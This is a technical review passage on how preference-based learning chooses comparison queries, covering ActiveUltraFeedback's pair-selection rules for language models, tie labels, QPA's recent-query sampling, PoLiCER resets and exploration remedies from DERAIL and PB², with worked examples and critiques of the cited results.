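For a language model, a query is usually a choice between two answers to the same prompt. The program can generate many answers and select two that are close or far apart in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing the pair. For each prompt, 30 open models each wrote an answer, an ensemble estimated each answer's reward and uncertainty, and a large language model replaced the human judge.

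The table shows the gains from training the same starting model on the selected data. "Fine-tuned" is the average gain on four benchmarks after direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. "Reward model" is the gain on a benchmark for reward models. Differences below 0.008 for "Fine-tuned" and 0.02 for "Reward model" are within the noise.

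| Rule | The two answers it picks | Fine-tuned | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random answers and one of the rest | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large model, one from a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose outcome is least certain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
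| Double Thompson sampling | Two that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe favourite and its toughest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | One that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The last two rules are new. DRTS draws a plausible reward for every answer from the ensemble's estimates and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's confidence interval and the bottom of the other's. If the intervals are 2.5 to 3.5 for answer A, 0.5 to 1.5 for B and −0.5 to 3.5 for C, DeltaUCB picks A and C, because A could be better than C by as much as 4. InfoMax picks B and C, because their order is the least certain.

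Melikidze and colleagues claim to match or beat earlier methods with one sixth of the data. This holds for fine-tuning, where 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the new rules did better than 60,000 chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by the three rules listed after DeltaQwen. For reward models, matching the full dataset without active selection took about 40,000 pairs, and random pairs did well. The new rules also reduce only the number of labels, since the program still has to generate 30 answers per prompt.

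Their explanation is that a large gap gives a cleaner signal than a comparison of two strong answers. But label noise can't be the main reason for the fine-tuning gains, because DeltaQwen has the highest fine-tuning score and uses no judge. It assumes that the large model's answer is better. Having a good answer to imitate and a poor one to avoid seems to matter more. The reward-model column is closer to the problem in robotics, and it gives weaker support for large gaps. DeltaUCB beats random choice by 0.061, but InfoMax, which ignores the size of the gap, does at least as well as random.

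### What a tie can teach

In B-Pref, however, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties and still led to higher returns. Whether a close pair is wasted depends on what the program does with the answer. The S-EPOA teacher has to guess, the CLARIFY teacher skips the pair, and a B-Pref teacher can declare a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives A a 0.9 probability of being preferred, but the two segments are equally good. Labeling the pair a tie produces a gradient of 0.4 that narrows the predicted gap. A random guess produces a gradient of 0.9 that narrows the gap half the time and a gradient of 0.1 that widens it the other half. The average is also 0.4, but the updates are much noisier. Skipping the pair leaves the error uncorrected, so a tie is the best label here, and a guess is still better than skipping.

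If A is in fact better but the teacher can't see it, skipping becomes the best option, because a tie or a guess teaches the model that a real difference doesn't matter. The teacher's threshold for a tie therefore matters a great deal. For clips that earn 20 on average, B-Pref's indifferent teacher calls gaps below 2 a tie, while the CLARIFY teacher skips pairs with gaps below 10 or 14. Labelling all of those skipped pairs as ties would erase differences that the agent needs to learn.

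The CLARIFY experiments don't show whether close pairs are useless, because they discard every unclear answer before training the reward model, including answers for pairs that are truly almost equal. Discarding these answers also affects LiRE, a competing method that ranks clips in lists and normally keeps near-ties as equal labels. Even without those labels, LiRE came within 8 points of CLARIFY on Walker in the 50% version. A fair test would use the same queries and the same teacher for all three treatments.

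Human labellers can indicate which case applies by either declaring a tie or passing. Their instructions should explain the difference, because someone who can't see which clip is better may well choose either option.

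## Queries drawn from outdated behaviour

A teacher's correct answer may not help the agent if the clips show behaviour the agent has abandoned. The program picks candidate pairs from stored experience, and late in training most of that experience comes from earlier policies. Suppose a two-legged robot crawls for 180 episodes, learns to walk, and has walked for 20 episodes by the next feedback session. If the program samples segments uniformly at random from all 200 episodes, 81% of pairs will show two crawls and only 1% will show two walks.

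Answers about crawling still improve the reward model. Say its average error per step is 0.30 on crawling and 0.20 on walking, and one batch of answers can fix most of either error:

| | Error on crawling | Error on walking | Average over stored steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| After answers about crawling | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| After answers about walking | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.275 |

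The agent is now choosing between slightly different ways of walking, and the answers about crawling leave its rewards for those as wrong as before, even though these answers are 12 times as useful by the measure in the last column.

Reward model errors on old behaviour can still do harm. If the model overrates crawling by enough, the agent goes back to crawling. PEBBLE also trains its agent on the whole replay buffer, so wrong rewards on old steps can distort what the agent learns about new ones. The argument against asking about old behaviour is only that, when answers are scarce, asking about newer behaviour usually helps more.

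### Testing whether the usual queries are out of date

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that drawing queries from outdated behaviour is why elaborate query rules often barely beat random choice. Their method, QPA, slightly outperformed DUO on Cheetah.

The paper first illustrates the problem with an agent that has to cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most 1 along each axis per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. The agent learns with PEBBLE from eight queries, one per session, each comparing two five-step segments. Uniform and disagreement sampling both tended to pick segments from places that the current policy rarely visited. An agent whose queries came from its latest segments did much better.

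The next test used Cheetah and two Walker tasks, walking and running. Hu and colleagues trained one version of PEBBLE with its usual disagreement rule and another with queries from recent behaviour only. At every session they also computed the log-likelihood of the queried segments under the current policy, which is the score DUO uses to pick trajectories. This score separates old from current behaviour sharply. If the policy draws an action from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, a stored action of 0.8 has a log-likelihood 4.5 lower than an action of 0.5. Over a 50-step segment of such actions, the difference is 225.

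The segments in PEBBLE's queries had a low log-likelihood. With recent queries, the log-likelihood was much higher and the agents reached clearly better returns. Hu and colleagues conclude that misalignment is the key factor behind poor feedback efficiency, but three tasks are too few to support that claim. Their rule picks at random among recent segments, so switching to it removes the disagreement score as well as the old segments. Removing the score probably matters little here, since Lee and colleagues saw no difference between disagreement and uniform sampling on Walker or Cheetah.

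In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues kept everything in QPA the same but drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer. Performance declined on the locomotion tasks. Because only the age of the clips changed, this is the best evidence that asking about old clips wastes queries.

They also give a bound that shows why errors on abandoned behaviour might not matter. The agent relies on a critic, a network that estimates the Q-function, which is the total future reward to expect after an action. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour, and $\alpha$ the average error that the critic adds when it learns from those rewards. Then

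$$\lVert Q^{\pi}_{r}-\hat{Q}^{\pi}_{\hat{r}}\rVert_{d^{\pi}}\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

The left side is the critic's average error in estimating the true Q-function over the states and actions the policy $\pi$ visits. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and Hu and colleagues use 0.99. In the crawling example, answers about walking reduce $\epsilon$ from 0.20 to 0.05, which lowers the first term from 20 to 5, while answers about crawling leave that term at 20.

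The bound covers only how well the critic evaluates what the agent already does. Improving the agent also requires estimating the value of actions it doesn't yet take, which the bound doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that the distribution of visited states stays the same after one more step, which fits steady walking better than moving from a start to a goal. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuitive explanation, not a tight result.

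### Recent queries and recent training data

QPA picks queries at random from a small buffer that holds only the latest episodes, usually ten. Since it doesn't measure disagreement, it needs only one reward model. This sampling method is one of QPA's two main changes to PEBBLE, which together take about 20 lines of code.

PEBBLE as Hu and colleagues ran it doesn't search its whole history either, because its query buffer holds only 100 episodes. On Walker, the comparison is therefore between the last ten episodes and the last 100, which is roughly half of the training done by the time the queries run out, after about 200 episodes.

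QPA's second change is to draw half of each of the agent's training batches from the whole replay buffer and half from the small recent one. Hu and colleagues call this "hybrid experience replay", which is unrelated to hybrid sampling of queries. It is meant to make the critic accurate on the behaviour that the teacher has just judged. After 200 episodes, the ten most recent make up about 52% of each batch, compared with about 5% under uniform replay. Once the queries have run out, QPA goes back to uniform replay.

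QPA also augments its data by cutting 20 pairs of shorter clips, 35 to 45 steps long, out of each answered pair and giving each new pair the original label. This takes no extra human time, but the better 50-step segment doesn't always contain the better 40-step clip.

### The gains over disagreement sampling

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE on nine tasks with a perfect simulated teacher and five runs per method. Both methods had the same number of queries on the same schedule. The table gives the final return, or the success rate in percent for the three robot-arm tasks at the bottom, with standard deviations:

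| Task | Queries | PEBBLE, disagreement | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
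| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

QPA has the higher mean on all nine tasks, which is some evidence that it helps, but most of the individual gains are uncertain. If the standard deviations describe the spread between runs, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for Walker walking and 0.04 for Walker running, and none of the other seven differences is significant at the 0.05 level. These values are approximate because the paper pools several evaluations per run. The gains on the arm tasks are only 5 to 7 percentage points, and those tasks also used recent buffers of 30 or 60 episodes instead of ten.

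QPA's lead over PEBBLE tends to be larger when queries are scarcer. On Walker walking, it was 467 points with 60 queries and 292 with 150, and QPA with 60 queries did better than PEBBLE with 150. On Quadruped running, the lead fell from 237 points with 600 queries to 86 with 1,000. This fits the diagnosis, since wasting some queries does less harm when a program has more of them.

The choice of queries accounts for only part of QPA's lead. SURF, which adds augmented data to disagreement sampling, reached 829 on Walker walking with 150 queries, close to QPA's 862. When Hu and colleagues added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped, and they describe combining these queries with the new replay scheme as indispensable. Augmentation helped on most tasks. Recent queries also improved MRN, a different algorithm.

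In a small test with people, two of the researchers answered 100 queries about Cheetah, skipping those they found too hard. QPA again learned more from the answers than PEBBLE did.

One pattern in the learning curves is relevant to the early gain that faded in 2022. On both Quadruped tasks, QPA was temporarily ahead of an agent trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving after the last query. When Hu and colleagues raised the query budget and spread the queries over all of training, QPA often learned faster than the true-reward agent, and on Quadruped running it also finished ahead. A reward model trained only on recent behaviour seems to need continual updating, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing after the queries stop and the model goes out of date.

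### Likelihood in place of age

A clip's age is only a rough guide to its relevance. If an agent tries a new gait for 15 episodes and then returns to the old one, a buffer of the last ten episodes may hold mostly clips of the abandoned gait, while older clips that are still typical have been dropped. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) chooses queries by their likelihood under the current policy rather than by age, much as DUO does.

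Heo and colleagues found that asking only such queries makes the guidance too local. The reward model overfits the earliest answers, and the agent then overestimates how well it will do. For example, if the first answers all compare ways of falling over, the reward model might learn that a higher torso is always better. When the agent later stands up, the model may give too much reward to standing on tiptoe, which nobody has judged. The critic adds up this error over future steps, so at γ = 0.99, a reward that is 0.1 too high at every step can inflate the critic's estimate by 10.

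Their algorithm, PoLiCER, therefore resets both the reward estimator and the Q-function that learned from it, using the critic's outputs to decide when. Resetting both makes sense because the critic would otherwise keep its old, inflated values after the reward model was corrected. A reset also removes the extra influence of early answers, which was one of the causes Clarke suspected.

Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the query rule. Retraining from scratch also helped uniform sampling in Clarke's CartPole experiments, so resets may well help however the queries are chosen. A fair test of the likelihood rule would compare it with other query rules using the same resets.

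### An agent that avoids the queries it needs

A program that asks only about an agent's current behaviour can get stuck if that behaviour results from a faulty reward. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *DERAIL*, a suite of small tasks that each test one ability. They tested a version of Christiano's method that takes its queries from runs of the current policy, so its queries are never out of date.

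Suppose the reward model correctly predicts 0.5 for a familiar state, and halfway through training the agent reaches a new state whose true reward is 1. The reward model has not been trained on this state, so its prediction is essentially random, say 0.1. The agent learns to avoid the state and produces no more clips of it, so the teacher never judges it and the prediction stays at 0.1.

The problem is worst on a task called Branching, where the agent must choose between two options ten times in a row and earns a reward only if all ten choices are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Learning from comparisons did worse here than methods that imitate an expert, whose training data includes the right path from the start.

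Freire and colleagues tried three remedies, with 15 runs each:

- **Slower policy learning** keeps the agent's behaviour varied for longer. It improved Branching modestly.
- **Random actions** replace 10% of the agent's choices while it records trajectories for the teacher, so about 65% of ten-step trajectories contain at least one. Across the whole suite, returns were comparable to the original method's or much higher.
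- **An exploration bonus** rewards the agent for behaviour that is rare in past queries. It helped on Branching but did badly on two tasks with many possible states, where the agent probably explored too much.

Hu and colleagues answer this worry by separating exploration by the agent from exploration in the choice of queries, and argue that only the first is useful. Soft actor-critic already encourages varied actions, and QPA did worse when they removed that encouragement. Searching the old buffer finds a rewarding clip only by chance. The random actions in *DERAIL* support part of this argument, since they change what the agent does but not how queries are chosen.

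But exploration is wasted if the agent's discoveries are discarded before they can appear in a query. On Walker, feedback sessions are 20 episodes apart and QPA's recent buffer holds only ten episodes, so half of all episodes are never eligible for a query. On Quadruped, where sessions are 30 episodes apart, two thirds are never eligible. Anything the agent discovers just after a session is dropped before the next one. With PEBBLE's buffer of 100 episodes, the same discovery would be eligible for five sessions on Walker.

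Disagreement sampling has an advantage here because several reward models will probably make different random predictions for an unfamiliar state. A clip containing that state should therefore rank high, while random choice among 100 episodes would usually miss it. So it seems sensible to ask most queries about current behaviour and a few about the older clips with the most disagreement. Hu and colleagues' experiment with 20% of queries from the whole buffer doesn't show whether this would work, because QPA has only one reward model and no disagreement score.

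### Queries that are both recent and varied

A recent buffer can be too small even when no discoveries are lost. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 episodes. Small buffers generally did better, and a buffer of 50 gave no improvement on the Quadruped running task. But shrinking the buffer further didn't always help, and they suspect that pairs from a very small buffer are too alike to be informative. Recent sampling can therefore have the same problem as similarity sampling, although it never measures the distance between two segments.

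One way around this is to train several agents. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) argues that existing methods explore the space of preferences poorly and settle too early on mediocre behaviour. Its algorithm trains one anchor policy on the learned reward alongside a population of deliberately different policies, each with its own replay buffer. For each feedback session, it takes recent trajectories from every policy and pairs them at random. Every clip then shows the current behaviour of some policy, but two clips can still look very different. Each extra policy needs its own steps in the environment, so the method saves human time but requires more simulation.

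*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a single agent, which explores behaviour close to its current policy that few queries have covered. Each batch of queries then mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. The reasoning is that the next policy update will move the agent towards nearby behaviour, so reward errors there would misdirect it immediately. This also addresses the gap in Hu and colleagues' bound, which ignores actions that the agent doesn't yet take. In the walking example, the program would ask about slightly longer strides, not about crawling.

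### Could outdated queries explain a gain that fades?

Early in training, all the stored behaviour is fairly recent, so a sampling rule that ignores age loses nothing. As the store grows, a larger share of its clips shows behaviour the agent no longer produces. This fits the 2022 experiment, where similarity sampling's curve on cartpole rose early and then declined.

Hybrid sampling also drew on stored experience, yet its gain lasted, so outdated clips can explain the difference only if similarity sampling selected more of them. It might have, because the distance between two old clips never changes, and a nearly identical pair from the first session scores just as highly for similarity in the last. Hybrid scores for an old behaviour fall once the teacher has answered a few questions about it, because the reward models then tend to agree on it.

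The opposite argument is equally good. If a trained cartpole agent's latest clips are the most alike of all, similarity sampling would ask about current behaviour, and its queries would fail because they are uninformative. The decline in the curve is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The Fisher information of the answers wouldn't settle the question either, because an answer about crawling can reveal a lot about the reward for crawling. The log-likelihood of the queried segments would help more. If it is much lower for similarity sampling than for hybrid sampling when the decline begins, outdated clips are a plausible cause, but if it is as high, they are an unlikely one.

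A more direct test measures how the answers change the reward models. Before a late session, the experimenter saves the models and holds out two sets of test pairs, one from fresh runs of the current policy and one from older episodes. After the session, the experimenter uses the simulated teacher's true reward to count how many pairs in each set the refitted models now rank correctly.

| Problem with the queries | Accuracy on old pairs | Accuracy on current pairs |
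|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Uninformative | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

The two trajectories in each test pair need to differ clearly in true reward, because otherwise the reward models can rank them wrongly without harming the agent. If accuracy on pairs from the current policy rises but the return still falls, the cause is something other than the choice of queries.

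Restricting similarity sampling to clips from the last ten episodes could also help distinguish the two explanations. If old clips caused the fade, it should shrink or disappear. If the pairs were too similar to be informative, the fade should remain or get worse, since clips from ten neighbouring episodes are more alike than clips from the whole of training.
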